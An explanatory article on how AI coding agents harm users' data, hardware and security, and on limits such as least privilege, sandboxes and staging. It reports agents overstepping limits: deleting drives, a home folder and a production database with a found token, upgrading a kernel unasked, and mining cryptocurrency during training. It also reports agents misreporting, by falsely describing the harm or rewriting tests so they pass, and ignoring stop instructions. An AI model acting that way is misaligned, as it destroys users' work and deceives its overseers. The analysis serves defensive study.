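# How AI programs can harm a user's hardware and security, and the limits set to prevent it

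## AI programs that act on a user's computer

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files, as well as answering in text. It is built around a language model, the same sort of system that produces a chatbot's replies. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI usage data, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues describe the difference between the two as one of delegation. People give an agent a job of several steps, which it completes by inspecting files, running commands and creating or changing documents, whereas they ask a chatbot questions and read its answers.

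Some agents do this work on a remote machine, so a bad command damages a computer that the user does not own. OpenAI's "dots", personal agents introduced in September 2026, each browse the web from their own cloud computer, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Products such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor can run on the user's own laptop, where a bad command can affect the laptop itself and personal data such as tax returns and saved passwords.

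Such programs have spread quickly. In a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by JetBrains (2026), a maker of programming tools, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used them daily. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly Codex users in June. By late August, the head of Codex put the number at 20 million, according to the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). These figures do not separate agents on the user's computer from agents in the cloud, so they may overstate how many people run one on their own computer. About a fifth of the June users were knowledge workers rather than developers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. Many of them have presumably never had to read a shell command,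 a line of text that tells an operating system to run a program.

### From a request to a command

Suppose a user starts an agent in a folder called Photos and types "tidy my photo folder". The harness, the ordinary software around the model, sends the model this message and a description of the available tools. The model cannot access the disk itself, but the text it produces can include a tool call, which is a structured request for one action. A sensible first call would be to list the folder's contents. The harness makes the list and adds it to the text that the model processes next.

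The list contains two subfolders, card1 and card2, copied from two memory cards after the same summer holiday. The model now generates a shell command:

`mkdir 2023 && mv card1/*.jpg 2023/ && mv card2/*.jpg 2023/`

This line tells the shell to make a folder for the year, move the first card's pictures into it, and then move the second card's. The harness may first ask the user for approval. If nothing blocks the line, the harness passes it to the shell, which runs it. The output goes back to the model, which generates another call or a closing message. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as the agent loop and notes that one session may repeat it hundreds of times.

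The command can destroy pictures. Cameras number their pictures, so both cards can hold an IMG_0412.jpg, and `mv` by default replaces a file of the same name without asking for confirmation. Whenever the cards share a number, the second move overwrites the picture from the first card. The command doesn't contain the word "delete", and `mv` prints nothing when it succeeds, so the model receives an empty result and may well report that the folder is tidy.

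A limit can sit at several places along this path.

| Point in the loop | In the photo example | Limits that fit there |
|---|---|---|
| The model generates a tool call | It proposes the two moves | Training and standing instructions that make careful commands more likely |
| The harness receives the call | It holds the line of text before anything has run | Rules for built-in tools, command filters, approval prompts |
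| The operating system runs the command | `mv` renames and replaces files | Sandboxes, and permissions tied to an account or program |
| The changes reach the disk | Pictures from one card take the place of others | Staging, which holds changes apart until the user accepts them; backups |

Where a limit is placed determines what information it can use. A filter in the harness has only the command's text, so one that blocks the deletion command `rm` will still allow the `mv` command above. The operating system can detect that `mv` is about to overwrite a file, but it has no record of what the user wanted.

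Harnesses come with built-in tools for common jobs such as reading or writing a file. Because the harness contains the code for these tools, it can check each file path before it acts. A shell command runs other people's programs outside the harness, so the rules for built-in tools do not apply to it. Even for built-in tools, makers differ on when to ask the user's permission. In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot ask before they write a file in the project folder, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor write without asking.

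### Inherited rights and least privilege

When a harness runs a command, the operating system starts a new process, which inherits the user identity of the process that launched it. *ParseGap* (2026), a test of eight coding agents, found that all eight pass approved command text to a system shell. Seven start the shell as a child process, and the eighth, Roo Code, sends the text to the shell in its terminal. The harness, the shell and `mv` therefore all run with the identity of the person who logged in. Traditional file permissions restrict access by user, so they can protect a user's files from other users but not from the programs she runs.

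An agent normally has the same permissions as the user who runs it, so one that sorts holiday pictures can also open tax returns. It normally cannot replace system files without an administrator's password, but most of the files people would be upset to lose are in their own folders. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) points out that any shell command the agent runs can also read passwords and access keys stored in environment variables, which are named values that a process passes on to the processes it starts.

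An AI agent has the same rights over its user's files as an ordinary program, such as a photo organiser bought twenty years ago. But a programmer fixed the organiser's actions before it went on sale, and because none of its code erases the home folder, it never uses its right to do so. Testers can run the same version repeatedly, and a fault that appears on one machine will appear on others until somebody repairs it. An agent has no fixed list of actions. Its next command can be anything the shell accepts, and depends on the request, on what it has just read and partly on chance. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a division of roles in which the harness has the user's privileges and the model chooses the names of the things on which those privileges act. If a stranger wrote some of the text that the model reads, the stranger may influence that choice too, which makes prompt injection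 possible.

AI agents differ from ordinary programs in the degree of risk. Ordinary installers also fetch and run code that their users never look at, and ordinary programs have bugs that erase things. But unused permissions, a tolerable risk in a program that has no code to use them, are much more dangerous in an agent that writes its code as it goes. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers*, a blog post from December 2025, notes that users rarely share their full privileges even with people they trust, yet a local agent generally gets them from the start. The post proposes treating the agent as a separate user with its own account and an explicit list of permissions.

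That remedy follows the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder stated in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The main reason was to limit damage from accidents or errors, so the principle applies even when there is no attacker. It also leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) applies the principle to a type of agent with broad permissions and adds that the limits should hold even when the agent meets unexpected input or only partly understands what the user meant.

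For the photo job, least privilege would mean letting the agent read and rename files inside one folder, with no network access and no right to replace an existing file. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), most agents instead receive a tool's full set of permissions, for instance access to the whole filesystem when a few project files would do. This is partly carelessness, but it is also hard to know at the start exactly what a job will need. Zhong and colleagues give ordinary reasons for leaving the project folder, such as programs that read configuration files kept elsewhere and package managers that write to shared directories. CapScope, the system proposed in *Authority Is Not a String*, tries to work out beforehand what a task will need. A separate model call receives only the user's request and the project's file tree and predicts the necessary files and commands.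 The agent is then limited to what was predicted. If the prediction is too narrow, the work stops, and if it is too broad, the agent again has permissions it does not need.

### What counts as interference

Interference is an effect on a user's device, data or protections that the user did not ask for and that leaves the user worse off. The overwritten pictures meet both conditions. The new folder 2023 is not interference, because it is part of what the user asked for. A small temporary file that the agent leaves behind is not interference either, because it does the user no significant harm, even though the user did not ask for it.

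An AI program that acts on a user's computer can cause the user to lose data. It can also stop hardware from working or use up its resources, for instance by filling the disk, running down the battery, or leaving a device with faulty firmware (the stored software that starts and controls it) so that it no longer switches on. And it can weaken the user's security by turning off a firewall, opening a private folder to others, or sending a stranger a copy of a password, which is then no longer secret.

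The best available count of such harm, by Zhong and colleagues, covers only files. They collected 290 public reports of agents misusing the filesystem, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of which 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Overwriting and other writes made up 44% of these, deletion 39% and leaked secrets 17%. Because the reports come from complaints, forum posts and vulnerability listings, the shares depend on what people notice and report. The study does not measure the rate of harm per hour of use or cover damaged hardware.

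The same loss can have different causes, which call for different remedies. In a mistake, the program does something that neither the user nor the maker wanted, as with the photo cards. In a design choice, the program works as its maker built it, and this leaves the user worse off. For example, the default settings may let an agent rewrite the editor's security settings without asking the user. In manipulation, an outsider supplies text or code that makes the program act against its user. Better models may reduce mistakes, but they will not change a default that the maker prefers.

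Real cases often have more than one of these causes. Zhong and colleagues sort 290 reports by where the failure occurred, and find that the model was involved in 168, the harness in 218 and the user's review in 105. These counts add up to more than 290 because a mistaken command usually needs a harness that lets it through. In 130 reports the program acted against the user's intent, while 21 involved prompt injection, so outsiders caused a small share of the problems, at least in this collection. The user's review is better understood as a check that failed than as another cause of interference, since a user who approves a command did not write it.

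### A deletion that the user approved

The definition is harder to apply when the user approves a command. If the harness had shown the user the photo command and she had allowed it to run, it would be unclear whether she had asked for the loss of her pictures.

Zhong and colleagues excluded reports in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action, but kept those in which the user had approved something unreadable. They found that uninformative approval prompts played a part in 31 reports. One example is a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. In another, the task was to replace one word in one file, and Codex asked the user to approve a dense line of shell script, with an option never to be asked again about the editing command in it.

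A user who approves a command has not necessarily asked for its result. If the prompt had read "replace 212 pictures with others of the same name?" and the user had agreed, the loss would be her own decision, even if she regretted it later. If it showed only the `mv` line, she consented to the command without consenting to its effect, and the loss is still interference. Harm to users who switch approval off is also interference, because they have accepted a risk, perhaps unwisely, but have not asked for any particular harm. Many users do this. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article in The Decoder, cites Anthropic's own usage data showing that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions behind them in more than 40%.

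One objection is that this makes interference depend on what the user understood. An experienced programmer would have spotted the danger in the `mv` line, so her click would count as a choice, while the same click by someone who missed the danger would count as an injury. A workable answer is to judge the prompt, not the user, by whether it stated the effect in terms the product's ordinary users can follow. As agents spread from developers to office workers, a line of shell script is less likely to meet that standard.

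### Restricting beforehand or repairing afterwards

A precautionary restriction is a limit set before any harm has occurred, and it applies whatever the purpose of the program's action. For example, a rule that the agent may not replace existing files in Photos would have stopped the bad move without anyone recognising it as bad. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary includes an early idea similar to the approval prompt, the "prescript", which is a rule to be followed before access that allows for human judgement about whether the access is needed.

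Detection and repair let the agent act freely and rely on the user to restore lost files from a backup once somebody or something notices the damage. This adds no burden while things go well, but it works only if the damage is noticed and can be undone, and the record on both is poor. In the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where its reaction is known. Most users noticed at once, but 10% found out only later and 8% remained unaware. Of the cases where the outcome of recovery is known, 40% involved total or partial permanent loss. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues that better detection before the event can lower the risks but not remove them, because the agent uses real authority based on model judgements that may be wrong or manipulated. Explicit constraints should therefore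 determine what the agent is allowed to do.

Precautions stop good actions along with bad ones. An agent that may not delete anything cannot clear out true duplicates, so a user who wants them gone must delete them herself or lift the rule. Restricting every action equally therefore blocks useful work unnecessarily. Among the cases with a known outcome, 31% were easy to put right, typically with a command that restores an earlier version of a file, and repairing that kind of damage is often less of a burden than preventing it. The filesystem built by Zhong and colleagues lets the agent change files freely in a staged copy, which the user can throw away. The agent must stop and ask before it reads something sensitive, such as a login key, because a leak cannot be undone and the key would have to be replaced.

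## How mistaken commands destroy files

Most of the evidence about agents destroying files comes from public complaints. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 205 came from GitHub, where software projects keep their code and lists of known faults. Another 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a public register of security flaws.

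The researchers sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents, in which a user suffered confirmed harm; 49 exploits, in which somebody demonstrated a way to attack a user; and 83 weaknesses, which were faults with no demonstrated harm. The study's figures on damage cover the 207 incidents and exploits, while its figures on causes cover all 290 reports. The count of harness faults can therefore include complaints about excessive approval requests, such as one that Codex on Windows required approval for every shell command, even though nobody lost a file.

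The researchers first labelled 100 reports by hand. They then had an AI agent label all 290, compared its labels with their own on the first 100, and reviewed its output manually. Some errors probably remain, so small differences between the counts mean little.

### What the agents damaged

When agents overwrote files, they replaced working code with placeholders, emptied files, or replaced real data with invented data. In one report, Codex replaced a 20,000-line file with a short snippet. This damage is easy to miss because the file still exists under its old name.

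In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project folder. It affected system files in 15%, the user's other files in 14% and secrets such as passwords in 13%. While installing an add-on, one agent corrupted a settings file outside the project, then deleted it along with the access tokens it contained. Even a perfectly enforced rule confining agents to the project folder would not have helped in the other 58% of reports.

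After causing harm, the agent carried on in 68% of cases, acknowledged the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account of what had happened in 11%. One agent deleted a user's files, brought back old versions as a supposed recovery, and then deleted everything again. Users spotted the harm immediately in 83% of cases, but often too late. Among the cases with a known outcome, 23% ended in total loss, 17% ended in partial loss, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair.

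None of this evidence gives a rate of harm per session, because nobody knows how many sessions ran without trouble. Just over two years of collecting produced 158 confirmed incidents among products with millions of users. Many losses go unreported, so we can't conclude from this count that harm is rare. A user may also blame the agent for something another program did.

For the same reason, the reports cannot be used to rank the products. Claude Code appears in 97 of them, Codex in 61, Cursor in 37, Gemini in 32 and Copilot in 28, while eight other harnesses account for the remaining 35. A popular product will draw more complaints, and so will one whose maker keeps a public list of faults.

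The reports are more useful for showing how things go wrong, though the counts in this table overlap.

| Where the failure occurred | Reports | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Model: wrong action | 130 | Wrong goal (76), wrong scope (50), incorrect use of a tool (27) |
| Model: instruction not followed | 56 | Ignored (38), lost during a long session (28) |
| Model: prompt injection | 21 | The model followed an outsider's text |
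| Harness: failed safeguard | 147 | Shell commands escaped the rules for built-in tools (77), a filter missed a command's effect (52), a sandbox fitted the work badly (41) |
| Harness: rigid policy | 130 | Fixed rules allowed harm or blocked legitimate work |
| User: automatic approval | 80 | The user had switched the prompts off |
| User: uninformative approval | 31 | The prompt did not make the effect clear |

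### Wrong goals and wrong scope

In 76 reports, the agent did a different task from the one the user had set. Claude Code, while reorganising a user's folders, deleted years of teaching material that it should have archived. Copilot deleted a folder that its user wanted renamed, losing a day's work. In a less obvious form of the problem, the agent rewrites a programmer's failing test so that it passes, but leaves the fault in the program. The commands in such cases are correctly written and run without an error message, so a check for broken commands would not detect them.

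In another 50 reports, the agent did roughly the right thing, but to too many files. One user asked Copilot to delete the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. Another told Claude Code to remove a folder only if it was empty. The agent ran a command without that condition and deleted the folder, which held files that existed nowhere else.

### Malformed commands

Incorrect use of a tool is rarer, with 27 reports, but it can destroy a great deal at once. Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog a command that deleted most of a user's Mac:

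`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first part makes the shell delete the listed folders and everything in them without asking for confirmation. Three of the names are ordinary project folders. The fourth, `~/`, is the shell's abbreviation for the user's home folder, so a command meant to tidy up also deleted everything the user kept there. Zhong and colleagues describe a related accident in which an agent tried to delete a file named `~` but did not mark the character as plain text, so the shell again interpreted it as the home folder.

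Windows uses the backslash to separate folders in a path, but many programming tools use it to mark a quotation mark as part of the text, and this conflict can make a command delete the wrong files. In July 2026 a Cursor user, Aleksey_Nm (2026), described one such case in *[Windows] Agent Shell*, a post on the product's forum. After converting some spreadsheets, an agent tried to delete one temporary folder. Its command had a backslash directly before the closing quotation mark, so Windows misread the path and the deletion spread to the whole D: drive. The drive's change log recorded about 210,000 deletions in some 40 seconds. The error messages listed folders far outside the temporary one, but the agent took them as a sign that the clean-up had failed.

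Cursor agreed with the user on the forum about the cause and said he had not misconfigured anything. It called this a known pattern and gave no date for a fix. Makers rarely confirm how a particular deletion happened, so this case is better confirmed than most.

The fault also occurs in more than one product. The collection by Zhong and colleagues includes an earlier case in which Cursor deleted more than 350 GB because of broken quotation marks, even though two file-protection settings were on, and a Codex report in which several shells in a row misread a deletion command. Better models may write fewer such commands, but the harness could also work out which folder a command will actually delete before running it. This would help whichever model wrote the command.

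Even a correctly written command can run in the wrong folder. Claude Code once prepared to empty a folder of build files with a command meaning "delete everything here". After the user interrupted the session, the shell lost its record of the current folder, and "here" then meant the top folder of the project.

### Instructions ignored or lost

Many users try to prevent such accidents by writing rules. Claude Code, for example, reads the user's standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. In 38 reports, the model did not follow an instruction that was available to it. One user's file explicitly forbade a command that discards stored changes, but the agent ran it and destroyed three days of work. Another agent deleted an entire project four times in one session, although the user had told it not to delete anything.

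An agent that works well in a trial can still delete data in real use. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, tried an OpenClaw agent on a small test inbox, where it behaved as she intended. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, the agent then began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages in her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

In 28 reports, the instruction had disappeared from the text the model processes. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness compacts the earlier part of a long session into a shorter text. A rule the user typed at the start, such as "never touch the originals", may be lost. One user found that Claude Code obeyed restrictions on changing the project's history until the session was compacted, then rewrote it. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone cannot fix this, since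 no model can follow a rule it no longer receives. The harness would have to keep the rule in the model's text or, better, enforce it without relying on the model.

### The junction deletion of September 2026

Even a cautious plan can end in a large loss, as happened in September 2026. A developer asked Claude Code to make eleven repairs to software that analysed old stock-options data. The agent was supposed to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went well. The eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", a test copy of the project.

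The mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction looks like a normal Windows folder but points to another folder on the same computer, so opening it shows that folder's contents. These junctions pointed back to the developer's live files. To delete a junction safely, a program must remove only the pointer, because deleting a file "inside" the junction deletes it from the folder the junction points to.

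The project already had a script for building the mirror, but it could not refresh an existing one. According to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, the agent therefore wrote its own clean-up script to remove the old copy first. The script guarded against only part of the danger, though the two reports describe the gap differently. Volny.centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech report with the fullest account of the mechanism, explains that the script avoided following symbolic links but not junctions, which are a different kind of pointer. It therefore went through the junctions into the live folders and deleted what it found. TechRadar says the script protected the junctions themselves but not the folders beneath them.

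The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Of these, 7,332 were the old test copies it was meant to delete, and the other 48,218 were live. It removed more than 500 files a second, so a person watching the screen would have had little chance to save much.

Git, the program that most developers use to record successive versions of their files, keeps those versions in a hidden folder inside the project. The script also deleted the parts of that folder that held the stored contents and the history. A list of 7,221 file paths survived, but Git could not restore the files from it. The agent then noticed the damage and reported it, writing "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something."

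The press reports of this incident rely entirely on the developer's own evidence, which consists of a single Reddit post, since deleted, and logs that the developer published. The mechanism is believable, however. *Add os.junction & pathlib.Path.junction_to*, a Python forum thread, confirms that Python classes junctions as directories, not symbolic links. A discussion on the Python bug tracker from the Windows 7 era records that Python's standard test for links returned "False" for junctions, so human programmers had run into the same problem long before. The collection by Zhong and colleagues also contains an earlier report that Claude Code followed junctions while removing working copies of a project and deleted the user's Windows profile folders.

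### A drive, a home folder and a company database

Antigravity, Google's agent-based programming tool, emptied a user's D: drive shortly after its launch in November 2025. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) identifies the user as Tassos M., a Greek photographer who knew a little web programming and was building a program to rate and sort pictures. He needed to restart a server, and Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part* reports that he asked the agent to clear the server's cache of temporary files. The agent's command instead deleted the contents of the drive, bypassing the Recycle Bin. He was using "Turbo mode", which runs commands without approval.

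The account is Tassos's own, though he published a video of the agent's output that supports it. Google told The Register only that it was aware of the report and was investigating. The agent attributed the loss to a command that appeared to have targeted the top level of the drive. This explanation is plausible, but the model generated it after the event in answer to an angry question. Most of the lost files turned out to have copies on another drive.

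In August 2026, the developer Guillemot lost his home folder during a test of a safeguard against such deletions. In *Bad news*, a thread of social media posts, Guillemot (2026) wrote that he was tired of agents filling his disk with temporary files. He had asked Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models, for a script that would give each agent its own temporary folder and clear it afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reconstructs what followed. The harness classified the work as risky and passed it to less capable models, ending with Claude Opus 4.8. That model tested whether the script would identify the home folder as too dangerous to delete, and it did. But the test's clean-up step reused the variable name from the test, so it deleted the home folder.

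Guillemot lost 700 GB of data and a week's work, and at first wrote that everything was gone. He later recovered most of it from version history, session logs and other traces. Early posts about such accidents can overstate the loss, and this account also comes from the user himself. Tom's Hardware suggests that the change of model contributed to the error. Fable might have caught the repeated name, but this is only a guess without running the same job on Fable.

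In the PocketOS case, an AI agent destroyed data stored outside the user's own computer. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies, and on 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 in a test version of the product. According to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, the agent hit a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting some storage at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token, a digital key, that it had found in an unrelated file. The storage belonged to the live database. One request deleted it in nine seconds, with no confirmation required, and the backups were lost too because they were stored too close to the original.

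Repairing a login in a test system did not require permission to delete a live database, but the agent could read a file containing a token that granted it. In practice, an agent can do whatever the keys it can find allow. A sandbox that protects local files from changes would not have prevented this deletion if it still let the agent read the token and contact Railway.

Only Crane's word supports his description of the agent's steps, but Railway confirmed that it had resolved the incident and restored the data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The monitor labels that summary as AI-generated, so it adds little independent support. The agent's statement that it had guessed and broken its rules is also weak evidence because, as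 Live Science notes, models generate such statements from patterns in their training data and the conversation so far.

### Missing backups and shared blame

Many people who read these stories blame the user. The junction post drew more than 1,400 responses in five days, and Reddit's automatic summary, as quoted by TechRadar, called the incident "a major skill issue". Commenters said that the developer should have regularly copied the work to a remote site such as GitHub, and should not have given an agent access to live data without a remote copy. The developer largely agreed, writing that he had not been using GitHub properly. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) explains that the local Git records were no substitute because they were stored in the same place as the files they were supposed to protect, so one deletion could destroy both.

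This criticism is fair about why the losses became permanent. With a recent copy on a disconnected drive, the user in the junction case would have lost only an afternoon, and Guillemot, who ran agents constantly, had no daily backup. The critics are also right that a human programmer's careless script could have done the same damage.

The critics' argument is less convincing as an explanation of why the deletions happened. The junction developer had told the agent to work on copies, a precaution the critics recommend. Tassos was not a professional, and Google advertised Antigravity to hobbyists as well as developers. Windows Central reports that when people told him he should have used a backup or an isolated environment, he answered that nothing during the setup had suggested either. He accepted part of the blame for trusting the tool and gave the rest to its maker for letting such a command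 through. That seems reasonable, particularly for products whose buyers may never have seen a command line.

Backups have limits too. They do not restore work done since the last copy, and at PocketOS the request that deleted the database could also reach the backups. The company had to depend on copies that Railway kept elsewhere.

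## How software can disable or wear out hardware

Software harms hardware less often than it harms files, but the damage can range from a nuisance to a computer that no longer switches on, which a backup cannot repair. The table lists four effects and the furthest any known AI case has gone.

| Effect | What the software has to reach | Furthest documented AI case |
|---|---|---|
| The machine no longer starts | Start-up files on the disk, or data in the firmware | Broken start-up files, which the owner could repair; no firmware case |
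| Physical damage or wear | Flash memory, or voltage and temperature controls | Heavy wear on solid-state drives; no known breakage |
| Resources taken | Processor time, storage or power, usually with ordinary user rights | Full disks and unrequested downloads on users' machines; cryptocurrency mining only on a developer's servers |
| Connected devices act unasked | A tool linked to the home's devices | A demonstration by researchers on their own accounts |

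### Machines that no longer start

When a user switches a computer on, the firmware tests the hardware and runs the boot loader, a small program on the disk. The boot loader starts the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel starts everything else. If a command damages the boot loader or the kernel, the computer stops partway through starting, but its parts still work, so the owner can start it from a USB stick and repair the disk. Damage to data that the firmware itself needs is much worse, because the computer may fail before it can read a USB stick, a state engineers call "bricked".

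In the best-known AI case, from 2024, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had written a program of a few hundred lines that let Anthropic's model Claude run commands on his laptop. He asked it to log in to a desktop computer. According to Neowin, the agent went beyond that task and installed updates, including a new Linux kernel. Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence* quotes Shlegeris as saying that the new kernel did not appear after the update, so the agent edited the boot loader's configuration, and the desktop no longer started.

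Shlegeris had walked away and forgotten that the agent was still running. He came back about ten minutes later and found that it had logged in and begun upgrading the system. He wrote that by then he "was amused enough to just let it continue", so Neowin gives him part of the blame. However, he had asked the agent only to log in. Installing a kernel requires administrator rights, so the agent must have had them on the desktop. An account without those rights would have let it log in but not upgrade the system. Restricting its access to the laptop's files would not have helped, because the damage happened on the desktop.

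In March 2025 a fault in Claude Code's automatic updater, rather than a model's decision, disabled some computers. Techzine's *Bug in Claude Code led to faltering hardware* reports that the updater altered normally restricted system folders if the user had installed Claude Code with full administrator rights. Some machines became unstable or crashed, and users had to start a separate rescue system to repair the file permissions. The hardware was sound, despite the headline. Anthropic fixed the fault and published a repair guide, *Common installation issues*, which explains how to open the affected disk from another system. The guide also advises users to install the program in a folder their own account can write to, which applies the principle of least privilege to the harness because the updater no longer needs administrator rights.

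In a more recent complaint, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the user lasertiger claims that OpenAI's Codex wrecked systemd, the program that starts most services on a Linux machine. The user puts the cost at more than $10,000, and the only evidence is the user's own account. The complaint lists a version of Linux built for Amazon's cloud, so Codex was probably running on a rented machine.

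All of this damage was to data on disks. There appears to be no public report of an AI agent bricking a computer by damaging its firmware, though an agent with administrator rights could run the same firmware update tools that its user can.

### Physical damage and wear

As of October 2026, there appears to be no public report of an AI agent physically breaking a user's hardware, although software can in principle do so. Chen and Oswald showed in *PMFault* (2023) that someone with administrator rights on certain server boards could raise the processor's voltage far enough to destroy it. The attack depended on a management chip that ordinary laptops lack.

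Software wearing out hardware is better documented than software disabling it. A solid-state drive, the usual storage in a modern laptop, keeps data as electric charge in cells, and each cycle of erasing and rewriting degrades a cell slightly. Makers therefore guarantee a drive only up to a total amount of written data, typically about 600 terabytes for a 1-terabyte model. Because no single write does noticeable harm, a program can use up this allowance without triggering an error.

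Codex wrote excessive logs to users' drives for months. In June 2026 Rui Fan, a software developer, found that his drive had recorded about 37 terabytes of writes over 21 days, most of them from one Codex log file. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI Codex has a bug that could kill your SSD* explains that Codex was logging its own activity at the most detailed level available, including the opening of routine system files. It also ignored the standard setting for reducing such logging. At that rate, the drive would record roughly 640 terabytes of writes a year and exceed its guaranteed write total in less than twelve months.

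The log was hard to notice because Codex deleted old entries almost as fast as it added new ones. *Un bug di OpenAI Codex può danneggiare gli SSD* (2026), an Italian report, describes about 36,000 new entries in 15 seconds, with almost no change in the number stored. A user checking free space would have seen nothing wrong. Only the drive's internal counters, which few people read, showed how much data had been written to it.

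The yearly figure assumes that Codex runs around the clock. At the same rate, running it eight hours a day would take nearly three years to write 600 terabytes. The German blog post *OpenAI Codex* points out that drives often outlast their guarantee, and Fan put the wear on his drive at a low two-digit dollar amount. The post also mentions an estimate of a few million dollars for all users between March and June, but Codex produced that estimate and nobody has checked it against real drives. None of these reports describes a drive that failed.

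By 23 June, OpenAI had merged three corrections that together should remove about 85% of the writing. A machine like Fan's would still write nearly 100 terabytes a year and reach the guaranteed total in a little over six years. The German post traces the fault to a change made in February. The Italian report counts at least eight complaints about it since April, about two months before the corrections.

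The harness wrote the log with its own code, and the model had no part in the fault. Approval prompts and command filters check only the model's requests, so they could not have caught it.

*Do AI Coding CLI Tools Destroy SSDs?* (2026), a survey of such faults published by Classmethod, mentions a report that Anthropic's Claude Desktop, like Codex, wrote too much data, in this case 8 to 13 gigabytes in one hour. The Mac's operating system issues a warning when a program averages about 99 kilobytes a second over a day, or about 8.5 gigabytes in total, so Claude Desktop reached roughly the daily threshold in an hour. The survey also describes a check of its author's own Mac, which showed no such warnings in the previous week. Because the check covered only one machine and Classmethod resells Anthropic's products, the check is weak evidence of how many users the fault affected.

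### Processing power, storage and electricity

A program needs no special permissions to use up a computer's resources. Any process can normally keep the processor busy, which drains the battery, and fill the user's share of the disk. The operating system divides these resources among programs but cannot determine whether their work is useful.

The clearest case of an AI agent diverting computing power happened at the company that developed it. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent model, on servers at Alibaba's cloud business. The company's firewall detected attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining, which uses huge numbers of calculations to earn digital money. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder. When the alerts returned over several runs, the team compared them with the training records and found that they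 coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

The agent had used graphics processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, and in one instance had opened a connection from a server to an outside address. Neither was part of any task it had been given. The paper attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. It does not report how many episodes occurred or how much computing power was lost. The evidence comes from the developer's own logs, but two separate sets of records match, which makes an outside intruder unlikely.

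There seem to be no public reports of a comparable case on a user's own computer. Users do not normally train agents in this way, and the ROME team later added examples of safe behaviour to the training data. If an agent started mining on a laptop, the owner would probably notice a loud fan, shorter battery life and slower performance before any lasting damage occurred, while on a rented cloud server the first sign might be an unusually high bill.

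Some users' machines have run out of storage, mostly because of faulty logging. Claude Code once had a logger that added an entry whenever an operation took longer than 75 milliseconds. As the log file grew, writing to it began to take that long, so each entry caused another. Classmethod cites one case in which the log reached 42 gigabytes in a week, and another in which Claude Code's stored file versions took up 300 gigabytes. Codex's logging could fill a disk as well as wear it out. *Disk space exhaustion when leaving Codex open*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a user's script for stopping Codex and clearing its log files whenever they grew too large.

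Google's Chrome browser takes up storage by design. In spring 2026 the computer scientist Alexander Hanff reported that Chrome was downloading a file of about 4 gigabytes without asking. The file holds Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the user's machine and powers features such as writing help and scam warnings. In Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*, the reporter describes finding the file on one Mac but not on a second Mac or a colleague's laptop. When the reporter deleted it, Chrome downloaded it again within minutes.

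Google responded, according to PhoneArena's *Chrome is silently reserving 4GB on your device for no apparent reason*, that Chrome removes the model from devices short of resources, and that since February it had been introducing a setting that removes the model and keeps it off. Hanff had written that home users could keep the deleted model from returning only by changing Chrome's hidden experimental settings or uninstalling the browser. Both may have been right at the time, since the new setting was reaching users gradually. By August, users could switch the feature off in the browser's settings, according to *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (Kerns, 2026). Google now states on its support page that the download needs about 20 gigabytes of free space. The model still occupies about 4 gigabytes, and the rest is a reserve that makes the download less likely to fill a small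 disk.

Whether the download counts as interference depends partly on the machine. Four gigabytes are trivial on a large drive with a fast connection, but they matter on a nearly full laptop whose owner pays for data. A model on the device can also check a page for scams without sending it to Google, which some users would choose if asked. Hanff's environmental objection is weaker, because his estimate of about 30,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent if the file reaches 500 million devices comes to some 60 grams each. Downloading the file again after a user has deleted it is harder to defend, because Chrome's default reversed her decision about her own disk.

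### Unwanted control of connected devices

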